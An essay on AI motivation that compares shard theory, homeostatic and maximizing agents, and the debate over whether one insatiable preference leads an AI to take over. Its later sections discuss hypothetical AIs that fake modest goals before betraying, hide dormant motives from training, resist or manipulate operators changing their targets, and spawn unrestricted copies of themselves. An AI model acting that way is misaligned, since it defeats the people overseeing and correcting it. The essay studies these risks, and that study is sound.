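Separate learners can also create a new problem if each one estimates future reward as if it will control the agent from the next step onwards. Suppose an agent stands between food and water and can reach only one of them. One learner values only food and the other only water, each reward is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

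| Action | Value to the food learner | Value to the water learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the water | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait one step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each learner assigns only a small loss to a short wait, because its estimate assumes that it will control the agent afterwards. The agent therefore waits, and because the totals are the same at the next step, it waits again. Like Buridan's ass, it never reaches the food or the water, although a single learner would have gone straight to one of them.

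An open-ended motive makes this mistake more dangerous. Suppose the hungry worker, whose job gives a reward of 6 per step, has separate learners for the job and the hunger, each with a discount factor of 0.99. The job's learner counts a meal as a loss of 6, because its estimate assumes the agent will work at every later step. The hunger's learner assumes the agent will start eating at the next step and continue until the deficit is gone, so it estimates the harm of waiting one more step at only about a hundredth of the square of the deficit. The agent would therefore not eat until its deficit reached about 25, and would die before then if a deficit of 10 were fatal. The far-sighted single learner in the earlier example ate at 4.

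The designer can avoid this by training each learner to base its estimates on what the whole agent will actually do. The food learner then learns that waiting leads only to more waiting, which is worth nothing. After enough training, the learners' estimates add up to exactly what one learner would calculate from the sum of the rewards. Whether the job can override hunger then depends on the rewards and no longer on the number of learners, though that number may still affect how quickly the agent learns to eat.

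## Shard theory: drives that act only when triggered, 2022 to 2025

The learning agents in those experiments had the drives their designers gave them. In 2022 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorems, proposed shard theory to explain how people and machines acquire motives that nobody gave them directly. According to the theory, an agent learns many separate motives, each of which affects decisions only in certain situations. If this is right, hunger may not influence a decision a woman makes after lunch, even if that decision determines whether she will have food in ten years.

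### How reward builds a shard

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes how one might form. When a friend smiles, a person's reward centre becomes active. Credit assignment, the process that traces a reward back to its causes, then strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such smiles, the person has a friendship shard, which inclines them to see the friend again.

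The person ends up valuing the friend's company, which need not be the same as the reward that taught her to value it. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope made a similar point about the language model GPT-4. Its developers trained it to reduce its errors in predicting text, but he does not think its goal is to reduce them.

A hunger shard would form in the same way, and Keramati and Gutkin's formula suggests when it would be active. In the earlier example, a unit of food gave a reward of 5 at a deficit of 3 but −1 at the setpoint. Learning would therefore strengthen thoughts of food in a hungry animal and weaken them in a full one. The resulting motive would respond to an empty stomach or the smell of cooking and otherwise stay inactive.

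*Shard Theory*, an overview of the work, describes shard theory as a research programme for explaining how an agent's rewards relate to the values it learns. The programme does not yet have an agreed equation. Pope and Turner say that shards combine through a kind of bidding, in which an active shard makes the agent more likely to adopt plans that, according to the agent's own model of the world, lead to what the shard favours.

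### Why a sated shard drops out of the sum

Two simple formulas, which are not part of the theory, bring out the difference between shards and values that an agent adds up. An agent that adds up its values scores a plan like this:

score = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + …

Each *v* is the value of the plan's consequences for one motive. An agent made of shards scores it like this:

score = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃ + …

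Here *b* is how strongly a shard favours the plan when fully active, and *a* is how active the shard is, from 0 to 1, when the agent chooses.

In the first formula, hunger's term depends on how hungry the plan will make the agent, so a well-fed agent still takes into account a famine ten years away. In the second, the term also depends on how hungry the agent is now. If *a* is zero, the hunger shard contributes the same amount to a plan that ends in starvation as to one that ends in a feast, so it neither blocks nor promotes either plan.

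This supports the no-domination claim, because a sated drive cannot affect a choice of career or of a film to watch. Leaving the drive out of such choices usually doesn't make the agent less likely to eat, since most plans have no effect on whether it eats. Problems arise with plans that affect whether the agent eats long after it has chosen them.

### A five-year plan after lunch

Suppose the woman with $10 million has just eaten and is deciding how to spend the next five years. She wants to open clinics with a friend. She has no other income, and she can't get back any money that she gives to the clinics. Food still costs her $5,000 a year, and she still expects to live for fifty years. She considers three budgets:

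- Keep $250,000, enough to eat for life.
- Keep $25,000, enough to eat until the five years are over.
- Keep nothing.

Her project shard is active because she is thinking about patients, and her friendship shard is active because the friend is sitting across the table. Her hunger shard is inactive. The project shard responds to the number of people the clinics will treat in five years, at one point for every $25,000 spent. If she keeps nothing, she will have to leave after six months to earn a living, and the clinics will achieve only a tenth as much. The friendship shard responds to the time she and the friend will spend together.

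| Shard | Predicted effect it responds to | Food for life | Food for five years | No food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Patients treated in five years | 390 | 399 | 40 |
| Friendship | Time with her friend | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Hunger | None while she is full | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 400 | 409 | 41 |

She chooses to keep $25,000, and gives up 45 years of food in return for 2.3 per cent more spending on clinics. She may know that the money will run out, but this knowledge does not affect her choice because no active shard responds to it.

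The project shard does keep her from the worst budget, since she can't run clinics if she can't eat. But it protects her food supply only for as long as the project needs her. A rival motive would have led her to pay for food through its whole time horizon, whether that was one year or all fifty.

In year six her hunger shard becomes active and probably wins most of her decisions. It scores very high on priority, but the money is already gone. If she had paid the clinics in yearly instalments, she could have changed her mind once she started to worry about food. The danger is therefore in choices she can't reverse, and the project shard favours such choices because a later change of mind would mean fewer patients.

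### When the shard responds to predicted hunger

Now suppose the hunger shard also responds when she imagines being hungry. Keeping $25,000 beats keeping $250,000 by only nine points, so the shard can reverse the decision by bidding more than nine points against the smaller sum. A weak shard is enough because the project gains so little from her food money.

The size of the bid may depend on how far away the hunger is. Suppose the shard bids 50 points against immediate hunger, and each year of delay cuts the bid by a fifth. Its bid against hunger five years away is then about 16 points, and she keeps the $250,000. If each year of delay cuts the bid by a third instead, the bid is under seven points and the original plan goes through.

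A person could plausibly learn to respond to hunger a few hours away. A hiker who packs sandwiches at breakfast is rewarded at noon, so credit assignment has to reach back only a few hours. The mice in Kim and colleagues' experiment reacted to food before eating it, but the food was only seconds or minutes away. People who start saving for their old age have not yet been rewarded for doing so. A shard that covers year six would have to generalize from much shorter delays, and whether it does is an empirical question about learning.

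Other influences could also protect her food while the hunger shard is inactive. In the post *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) examines whether the theory is true of people and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning. But ErisApprentice also argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. For example, if the woman has adopted the rule "never spend your last year's food money", she can apply it straight after lunch.

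Pope also described values as affecting which plans people think of, as well as which plans they prefer. Someone who imagines getting their mother out of a burning house thinks of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion throwing her body clear, though both would get her out. Most plans that people think of include meals, so a plan that leads to starvation may never come up for comparison. This protection is weakest for plans unlike any the person has met before. It could also fail against a plan that looks normal except for one line in the budget.

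A silent shard is more likely to be removed if the agent can change its own motives. Pope points out that a person might happily take a pill that made them a better programmer in one language than in another, but would want to go on being a good person. Suppose the woman could take a pill after lunch that permanently removed her hunger. The project shard would push her to take it if it saved her two hours a day, and the sated hunger shard would offer no resistance. She would probably refuse because she knows that people need hunger to stay healthy, but another shard would have to supply that reason.

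A hunger shard that responds to every predicted shortage has none of these weaknesses, but it is always active, because almost any future contains some risk of hunger. The main dispute in a later exchange about AI was whether such a drive is still modest.

### The case for agents that balance their drives

In 2025, LessWrong user faul_sname asked in *faul_sname's shortform* why so many people on the forum expected agents to look more like single-minded pursuers of one goal as they became more capable. The post contrasted homeostatic agents with unbounded consequentialists. A homeostatic agent has several drives that turn on when something runs low and turn off once the agent has what it needs. An unbounded consequentialist judges everything by its effect on one goal that is never finished.

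The argument for preferring homeostatic agents was that others can predict them. A thirsty homeostatic agent might betray a partner who stands between it and water, but the partner can see that coming. A machine that maximizes paperclips might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner because it calculates that doing so will eventually yield 0.01 per cent more paperclips. A partner has to understand such an agent's entire long-term strategy to know when it will become dangerous. Since being a trustworthy partner is an advantage, faul_sname expected homeostatic agents to remain competitive with maximizers.

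In one example, the leaders of a democracy need half the votes, but once they have those votes, they do not try to maximise their approval. In another, a landlord wants rent to meet needs such as food and status, and would stop letting the house if money could no longer help meet them.

The landlord is a weaker example than he seems, because status is one of Keynes's relative needs, which may be insatiable. faul_sname acknowledged that some corporations keep wanting resources however many they acquire. A commenter asked whether those corporations have more money and power than one's other trading partners. If so, most of one's partners could be homeostatic while those corporations held most of the world's resources.

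It is also unclear what an agent does when all its drives are off. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that living things are essentially motivated to maximize entropy (roughly, the variety of what could happen) within constraints, rather than to maximize reward. If so, copying an animal's homeostatic drives into a machine would copy only part of its motivation. A sated animal might also explore instead of lying down, which would make its behaviour harder to predict.

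Another commenter objected that anyone can exploit a homeostatic agent by manipulating the quantities it maintains or the signals it uses to measure them. For instance, an intruder could get past a guard by waiting until its alarm readings were normal. faul_sname replied that an opponent can also exploit gaps in a maximizer's model of the world. That is true, but making an agent's triggers easier for a partner to predict also makes it easier for an enemy to work out when the agent won't act.

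### A maximizer in disguise?

The most direct challenge came from a commenter who asked whether an agent, when a drive turns on, also tries to make future imbalances less likely or to stay in balance for longer. If it does, the commenter argued, it is an unbounded maximizer under a "paper-thin disguise". If it does not, it is probably weak, because powerful agents are those that can steer distant parts of the world into some target state.

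faul_sname accepted that the agent would look ahead. It would act whenever its model of the world predicted observations outside acceptable bounds, and would keep acting until the prediction was back inside them. But this is a drive to "decrease if above threshold", not to "minimize", and it would be only one of the agent's drives.

The distinction between minimizing a risk and accepting a small one is sound. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of running out of water, and each unit of effort halves that chance. An agent that minimizes the risk, like one seeking certainty, keeps working until it has a better use for its effort. An agent that accepts a risk of 1 per cent stops after three units, when the risk is about 0.6 per cent.

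The second agent's modesty depends on how long a period its threshold covers. The table's last column is for a harder problem, in which *n* units of effort divide the yearly risk by *n* + 1.

| Period over which the agent accepts a 1% risk | Effort if each unit halves the yearly risk | Effort on the harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 4 |
| 100 years | 9 | about 500 |
| 1,000 years | 13 | about 5,000 |
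| 1 million years | 23 | about 5 million |

The agent stops in every case, so the first half of the dilemma fails logically. In practice, an agent that wants a million years of secure water supply could still use enough of the world's resources to ruin its neighbours. The reply works only if the agent has a short horizon or an easy problem as well as a threshold. Which horizons and thresholds training would produce is an empirical question.

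The threshold applies to the water supply the agent predicts, which may differ from its actual supply. An agent could therefore bring its prediction within the bounds by deceiving itself. faul_sname expected training to remove this habit quickly, because an agent that convinces itself it has water still goes thirsty. That seems likely for shortages that arrive during training, but a false belief about the distant future could last a long time before anything corrected it.

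The two sides disagreed about the second half of the dilemma mainly because they disagreed about people. faul_sname saw people as undesigned homeostatic agents that are nevertheless highly capable. The commenter answered that people do pursue money, power and security without limit, and that the exceptions tend to accomplish little. Both descriptions fit the woman with $10 million, who stops being hungry after lunch but never stops pursuing projects. We can't tell from her case whether a person with only hunger would have become as capable.

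The commenter also clarified that a maximizer need not have one simple goal. An agent with a goal as messy as human happiness can still be a maximizer if it pursues that goal so hard that everything else suffers. Giving an agent many drives therefore doesn't answer the objection unless each drive also has a point at which the agent stops pursuing it.

### Which parts make the long-term decisions

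Another participant in the exchange accepted that training might produce an agent that behaves homeostatically, but did not find this reassuring. A large network trained until it behaves this way would probably contain many parts that maintain a balance and many that pursue long-term outcomes. The latter will determine any decision that matters only through its long-term effects.

This happened after lunch in the five-year plan. If an agent contains such parts, the claim is close to true by definition, because nothing else in the agent responds to the effects in question. An experimenter who watches the agent only in everyday situations could also see a well-balanced animal and miss these parts. The same participant made a related point about deception in reply to faul_sname, who had suggested that a maximizer would find it laborious to pretend to be homeostatic because it would have to keep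 deciding whether to stop pretending. The participant replied that the maximizer would need to decide only when a rare opportunity came up.

Most decisions also have short-term effects, however. A five-year plan determines what the agent does on Monday, when the hunger shard may be active again. If each day brings a one in a thousand chance that some short-term motive will make the agent give up the plan, the plan has only a 16 per cent chance of lasting five years. The long-term parts can avoid this by getting the agent to do something irreversible at the start, such as giving all the money away. They therefore have more control over the agent when a single act has lasting effects than when success takes years of steady work.

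### What training would have to reward

faul_sname answered with a question about where the long-term parts would come from. Training changes a network in whatever direction would have earned more reward. It would build a part that puts some distant goal ahead of the drives only if caring about that goal had already led to reward, and in a way that credit assignment could trace. If the part made a difference only in rare cases, the training signal would be weak, and the resulting behaviour would not be very sophisticated.

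The strength of this reply depends on how developers train the agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, training gives an agent almost no reason to care about a reward 1,000 steps away, but with a factor of 0.9999 the same reward keeps 90 per cent of its value. Developers who train an agent on projects that take thousands of steps, and reward it only for the finished result, encourage the kind of foresight that faul_sname expected to be rare.

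Even then, the training would reward foresight over the length of a project, not over decades. It could produce a part that cares only about finishing the current task, or one that cares about results however late they come. The two would behave identically in training, because no task lasts long enough to tell them apart. Which one a network learns depends on how it generalizes, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence about that.

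A part of an agent that is active in only one training episode in 10,000 receives few rewards and few penalties. Ordinary training would not build such a part directly, but if it arose as a by-product of a useful skill, such as planning, training might leave it in place. Inactivity could therefore protect a dormant long-term motive from correction, even though it prevents a sated hunger shard from influencing the agent's plans.

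Pressure can also come from outside any single training run. A commenter suggested that if developers compete and their agents gain more independence, the agents that last will be the ones that try to survive. faul_sname agreed, but saw no reason why they would also need an unlimited goal, which would only burden them. Survival can itself be an unlimited goal, though. Trying to live through the coming year is a satiable motive, but an agent that tries to live as long as possible belongs in the last row of the table, or beyond it.

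An experimenter could test the disagreement about training by giving several agents the same satiable drives and training them on tasks of different lengths. Once every drive was satisfied, she could offer each agent a choice whose only effects come after a longer delay than any in its training. Agents that had learned no motives concerning such distant effects would ignore them when choosing. If agents trained only on short tasks still consistently preferred one distant outcome, they would have formed long-term motives without being rewarded for having them.

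## The claim that one insatiable preference is enough, 2025

Participants in the shard theory exchange disagreed about whether training would give an AI any open-ended motives. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably would, and that even one such motive would make an AI dangerous, however many modest ones it also had. They reach this conclusion by adding preferences together, so a simple budget calculation can test much of it.

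### An insatiable sum

In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares combine a satiable preference for oxygen with an insatiable one for a better world. A diver with all the oxygen she needs would still take easy opportunities to improve the world for as long as they kept appearing. They write that the two preferences together make "an insatiable set of preferences".

They expect the same of an AI with a great many preferences. It might be able to satisfy nearly all of them with the energy from one nuclear power plant, but if a single preference were not fully satisfied, the AI would prefer to spend all the universe's remaining resources on it. A goal that the AI could never be certain it had met, or that it wanted to defend for ever, would have the same effect.

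The logic is sound: if extra resources always add something to one preference and take nothing away from the others, they always add something to the total. But this applies only to resources that the satiable preferences don't need. A person who wants to improve the world, for example, still needs air. The argument therefore supports the claim that satiable drives won't dominate an agent with plentiful resources, but it doesn't show whether those drives are protected.

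Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that an AI would have an open-ended preference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, discusses this step in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He quotes their book's claim that in a huge mix of complicated preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended". If each preference had an independent 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, a set of 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of including one, and a set of 1,000 would almost certainly include one. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because the same training shapes all of an AI's preferences. A method that reliably gave one preference a stopping point might do the same for the rest.

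Carlsmith also questions whether an AI would have many different motives. It might care only about some strange version of reward, for example, though that motive could be insatiable too. He expects Yudkowsky and Soares to point out that natural selection gave people many drives, some of them long-term. He replies that AI training is very different, in that developers can select more intensely and can deliberately look for motives they don't want.

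In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the reasoning about sums a simplification of a deeper point about how capable minds plan, so a flaw in that reasoning would not be enough to refute their conclusion.

### Food against a rival that never satiates

Suppose an agent divides a budget of *R* units between food and a rival motive. The value of *f* units of food is −(5 − *f*)² up to 5 units and zero beyond that, so the desire for food is sated at 5 units. Each unit spent on the rival motive adds *w*, however many units the agent has already spent on it.

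Below 5 units, a small extra portion of food adds value at a rate of 2(5 − *f*) per unit. The agent buys food until this rate falls to *w*, and spends the rest on the rival. If *w* is less than 10 and the budget is large enough, it buys

*f* = 5 − *w*/2

| Value of one unit of the rival (*w*) | Food bought | Food's share of a budget of 100 | Food's share of a budget of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.95 | 4.95% | 0.0495% |
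| 2 | 4 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When *w* is 0.1, the rival takes nearly all of both budgets, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. The agent buys 4.95 units of food with either budget, which is about 5 per cent of the smaller one and 0.05 per cent of the larger. When *w* is 10 or more, the agent buys no food, because even the first bit of food adds value at a rate of only 10. The size of the budget therefore affects food's share but not the amount bought, which depends on how valuable food is, compared with the rival, when the agent has very little of it.

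Food does better if the harm of going without it grows without limit. Suppose that having *f* units of food carries a cost of 1/*f* instead. A small extra portion then adds value at a rate of 1/*f*², so the agent buys

*f* = 1/√*w*

The agent buys 3.2 units of food when the rival's value per unit, *w*, is 0.1, 0.71 when *w* is 2, 0.32 when *w* is 10, and still a thousandth of a unit when *w* is a million. No rival with a finite, constant value per unit can reduce the amount of food to zero, because food becomes more valuable per unit than the rival once there is little enough of it. A satiable good has this guarantee against every such rival only if its marginal value rises without limit as the amount falls to zero.

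Strictly, food with a cost of 1/*f* is insatiable, because more food always reduces the cost slightly. If the curve levels off at 5 units, food becomes satiable again and the amounts given above stay the same.

A thousandth of a unit may still be too little to live on. If the agent needs more than 1 unit to survive, the harm must grow without limit as food falls towards 1, rather than towards zero, to keep it alive. If the harm is 1/(*f* − 1), for example, the agent buys 1 + 1/√*w* units, which is always more than 1. An agent that foresees its own death also has another reason to eat. If its satiable concern is for someone else's welfare, it has no such extra reason to act unless it depends on that person.

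### Which preference gets the rest

An insatiable preference doesn't necessarily get everything that is left over, because another insatiable preference may compete for it. Suppose an agent values a project at ln(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of units it spends on the project, and a rival use adds 0.1 per unit. Spending more on the project adds value at a rate of 1/(1 + *x*), which falls to 0.1 at 9 units. The agent therefore spends 9 units on the project and the rest on the rival, whether its budget is 100 or 10,000. Its preference for the project is insatiable, because more spending would always add value, but its spending on the project stops at a fixed amount, as it would for a satiable drive such as hunger.

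Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies similar reasoning to people whom advanced AI has made millions of times richer. On an optimistic view, their self-interested wants would satiate quickly, while their wish to do good would satiate slowly or not at all. Even people with a weak wish to do good would then spend almost everything on it. The arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but here the insatiable preference is moral.

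Forethought agrees that most resources would go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, but doubts that these would be moral preferences. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies just to own them. Others might want larger works of art than a rival has, which is a relative need in Keynes's sense. The woman with $10 million spends most of her money on improving the world, but a collector with the same appetite for food could spend most of theirs on paintings.

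How much today's billionaires give away provides little support for the optimistic view. Forethought estimates their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This is weak evidence, because it doesn't show what the rest of the money is for, and some billionaires may be saving it to give away later.

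Altruists might also gain a larger share of society's wealth by saving more than others. Someone who reinvests a 5 per cent return every year has 131 times as much after a century, while someone who spends the return still has only the original sum. Forethought points out that patient people can also be selfish or have mistaken moral views. If people make the most important decisions about the future early, patient savers may not have time to get ahead.

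### Wanting more without taking it

An AI that would prefer to have all the remaining resources might still not try to seize them. Carlsmith argues that its decision also depends on how satisfied it is with the alternatives, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. One open-ended preference gives the AI some reason to take over, but other reasons can outweigh it. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have practically no downside for the AI.

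Steeply diminishing returns can also make an AI cautious about a risky attempt, as in the proposal for risk-averse AIs. Suppose an agent with 1,000 units can gamble for a million, but will be left with 1 unit if it fails. The table shows how likely success has to be before the gamble is worthwhile, under the logarithm and the ceiling curve introduced at the start.

| How the agent values *x* units | Chance of success it needs |
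|---|---|
| Every unit equally: *x* | 0.1% |
| Logarithm: ln(1 + *x*) | 47% |
| Ceiling: 10*x*/(*x* + 10) | 98.9% |

All three preferences are insatiable, but only the first makes the agent reckless.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also assumes that an agent adds up its values with fixed weights. Shards may not combine this way, and rules about how to act may not either. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a rule against lying. She rules out lies, then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest thing to say or trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. An AI with a similar rule against seizing power could have an insatiable preference and still not seize power to satisfy it, however much it stood to gain.

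But Carlsmith doubts that absolute rules are a good idea for AI, and expects developers to give each rule a finite weight. A large enough gain can then outweigh the rule. Suppose breaking a rule costs an AI 1,000 points and each unit of resources is worth 1 point. The rule stops the AI from seizing 100 units but not 10,000. If the AI's preference for resources were capped at 10 points, no amount of resources would make it break the rule.

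The AI might also find a way to take over that the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith considers this most likely when an AI has many routes to power, since ruling out some leaves others open. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options developers can still restrict. If smarter-than-human AIs have strange motives, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down power. One insatiable preference may well be enough to make an AI take over if it could do so easily and safely, unless something rules out every way of doing so.

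### A small concern for humans

The budget calculation also suggests how people might survive alongside an AI with an insatiable preference. If the AI also had a small, satiable concern for people, their needs would take the place of food in the calculation. The AI would devote almost all its resources to the insatiable preference, but people could still get what they needed if that took few enough resources.

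Meeting people's needs would take a tiny share of such an AI's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky estimates that an AI that captured the Sun's energy would give up less than a two-billionth of it by letting the Earth keep its sunlight. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a small concern for people could matter, in a reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as treating fictional characters well. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would affect the AI's decision more than the extra resources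 would.

Suppose an AI values people's survival at *V*, keeping them alive costs *c* units, and each unit is worth *w* to its insatiable preference. The AI will spare them if

*V* > *c* × *w*

If *c* is a trillionth of the AI's budget, *V* only has to be slightly more than a trillionth of what the whole budget would be worth under the insatiable preference. But if *V* is zero, any *c* above zero is too much. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but won't give someone $77.18 just because he can afford it. That sum is the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth's sunlight would be of the AI's income.

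According to a transcript of a follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI would care even that much.

An AI could also have to give up more resources to spare people. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at about 50 per cent, partly because AI systems might fight one another. In a war, an AI that expanded a few days sooner might win a much larger share of all resources. If protecting people meant losing a tenth of what it could otherwise win, *V* would have to be about a tenth of the value of those resources, rather than a trillionth. Christiano also thought a weak AI might kill many people during a takeover because it had no easier way to win.

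Making all of an AI's preferences satiable wouldn't necessarily protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI could be satisfied with one solar system and still take ours. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. Christiano thought that a powerful AI could protect itself against people using much less than a trillionth of its resources, so this danger probably depends on how powerful the AI already is.

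### The wrong kind of concern

In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI is unlikely to care even a little about people. They give their reasons in another of the book's online resources, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* People pick up preferences from all kinds of ideas they encounter, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. Even if a young AI did pick up a concern for people, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the concern would survive once the AI began to reflect on its values and modify itself.

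They also consider an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They still expect a bad result, because an AI could have some human-like values without having the full set of human values, even at a low weight. The full set might guide how the AI used resources once its other values were saturated. With only some of them, it could give people plenty of resources but a life they would hate.

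For example, people who want to preserve nature might still want to remove parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might change them to suit its other preferences. It might also grant every wish, including a wish to destroy humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

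Soares had given Christiano a similar answer in 2023. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something like humans. But he thought the AI might replace people with a version it preferred, and he did not count that as sparing them.

The budget calculation can't resolve this objection, because it shows only how much a preference gets, not whether the preference is for the right thing. But if an AI's preferences can change one another, its open-ended preference might change too. For instance, a dislike of waste could give it a stopping point. Even so, a concern for people can tolerate less change, because it might no longer do them any good once altered, whereas an altered open-ended preference could still lead the AI to consume the universe.

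Carlsmith gives a reason why an AI's concern for people could be closer to what people want. Developers first train today's AI systems on a vast amount of human writing, so they learn early what people mean by words such as "helpfulness" and "honesty". He thinks this makes such ideas more likely to shape the systems' motives, though he acknowledges that an AI can understand an idea without caring about it.

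Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's future with that of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them, because people also want land and wood. The comparison is weaker for a single AI. The people who destroy chimpanzees' forests are often not the ones who want to protect chimpanzees, but an AI that cared about people would itself decide both what resources to take and whether to protect people. Soares's example of horses is more encouraging. Their numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them, but people still keep some because they like them.

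Even the right kind of concern for people might leave them with very little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AIs care slightly about human welfare, and humanity survives with a tiny part of the resources it could have had, though this could still be enough to meet everyone's needs. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that future a tragedy, because people could otherwise have filled the stars with "love and laughter and life".

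## Homeostatic goals for AI systems and tests on language models, 2017 to 2026

If one insatiable preference is enough to make an AI dangerous, a designer could try to build an AI with mostly satiable goals. Roland Pihlakas has argued for this since 2017, when he published *Making AI less dangerous*, a blog post on goals modelled on homeostasis. He followed it in 2018 with a project proposal on agents that people can correct and interrupt, and in 2025 he reworked both into *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. He and his collaborators have also tested whether existing language models can pursue such goals, and found that the models could for a while but often failed within a hundred steps.

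### A penalty on both sides

In Pihlakas's design, an agent has several objectives, each with a target. Its reward at each step is

reward = −[*w*₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + *w*₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

where each *w* is the weight of one objective. The reward is zero when every quantity is on target and negative otherwise, and an excess costs as much as a shortage of the same size.

Suppose an agent is four units short of food and two units short of water, and both weights are 1. Its reward is −(4² + 2²), or −20. A unit of food would raise this to −13 and a unit of water only to −17, so the agent eats. After a second unit of food the two deficits are equal, and the agent then alternates between eating and drinking. With equal weights, the agent works on whichever need is furthest from its target. If water had a weight of 3, a unit of water would raise the reward by 9 and a unit of food by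 only 7, so the agent would drink first.

Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's agent, this one receives a penalty at every step in which it has a deficit, so it would leave the cold room in the earlier example no matter how far ahead it planned.

A satiable motive can dominate an agent that sends effort to the largest deficit if the motive's target is nearly out of reach. If one quantity is 100 units off and a step of work closes only 0.1 of the gap, that step still adds almost 20 to the reward, because 100² − 99.9² is 19.99. A unit of water adds less than this until the agent is about 10.5 units short of water, so the agent will go thirsty to pursue an objective it can barely improve. Pihlakas calls such an objective a sort of "negative utility monster" and thinks the agent would have to abandon it, but the formula contains no rule for doing so.

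The agent also has to decide how long to stay with one need. If food and water are ten steps apart, an agent that takes one unit per visit spends one step in eleven eating or drinking, while one that takes twenty units per visit spends two steps in three. Pihlakas accepts that some unequal treatment of needs is necessary, and that working out how much takes planning. The mice in Richman and colleagues' experiment may have avoided wasting time on travel by switching so rarely.

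### Rest, stakes and interruption

Pihlakas argues that an agent with a goal of making 100 paperclips will make about 100 and then idle, provided the other quantities it regulates are also in range. He acknowledges that it might keep checking its work. An AI with a strict safety rule could spend the universe's resources verifying that it had done no harm, so he wants such checks to have diminishing returns too. Diminishing returns would prevent this only if the agent has another use for the resources or prefers not to spend them, as the earlier halving example showed.

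He also expects lower stakes, since an agent that has reached its targets has nothing more to gain. This is true near the targets, but the stakes are very high far from them because deviations are squared. A quantity 100 units off target adds a penalty of 10,000 at every step.

The claim about interruption needs an extra assumption. Suppose an operator wants to lower the paperclip target from 100 to 50. If the agent judges the future by its present target, it will expect a penalty of 2,500 a step for having 50 paperclips, and it has good reason to stop the operator. Pihlakas therefore assumes that the agent expects its targets to change and judges each moment by the target in force at the time. Such an agent loses nothing when the operator changes the number. But it could also save itself work by persuading the operator to set every target at the level it has already reached. Pihlakas says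 that the agent should neither resist changes nor bring them about, and that how to achieve this still needs to be worked out and tested.

### Goals without a limit

Pihlakas thinks some goals can't have a target. An agent may need to accumulate money or guard against future risks, and more money or more protection can always help. For these goals he borrows diminishing returns from economics, using a curve such as the logarithm, so an agent with two open-ended goals does best by pursuing both. As the earlier budget examples showed, diminishing returns protect a rich agent's targets better than a poor agent's.

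Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, also describes a stricter rule, which Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2021. The agent first brings its safety objectives up to a threshold, and only then pursues the open-ended ones. This gives the satiable goals complete priority, which has two drawbacks. The agent would give up any amount of money to prevent the smallest shortfall in safety, and if it could never reach one of the thresholds, it would never pursue its other goals. Pihlakas prefers to treat many safety objectives as soft constraints, which an agent can trade away a little but not a lot.

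### Lunch and the fortress

One reader of the 2025 post objected that the agent could get another agent to take extreme measures for it. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is lazy, in that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant to it. It won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the code that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to make the paperclips more secure. Armstrong had raised the same worry about satisficers in 2011.

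The reader argued that giving the agent several objectives doesn't obviously help, because the agent doesn't have to choose between them. It can pursue one objective while a helper pursues another, such as eating lunch while the helper builds the fortress.

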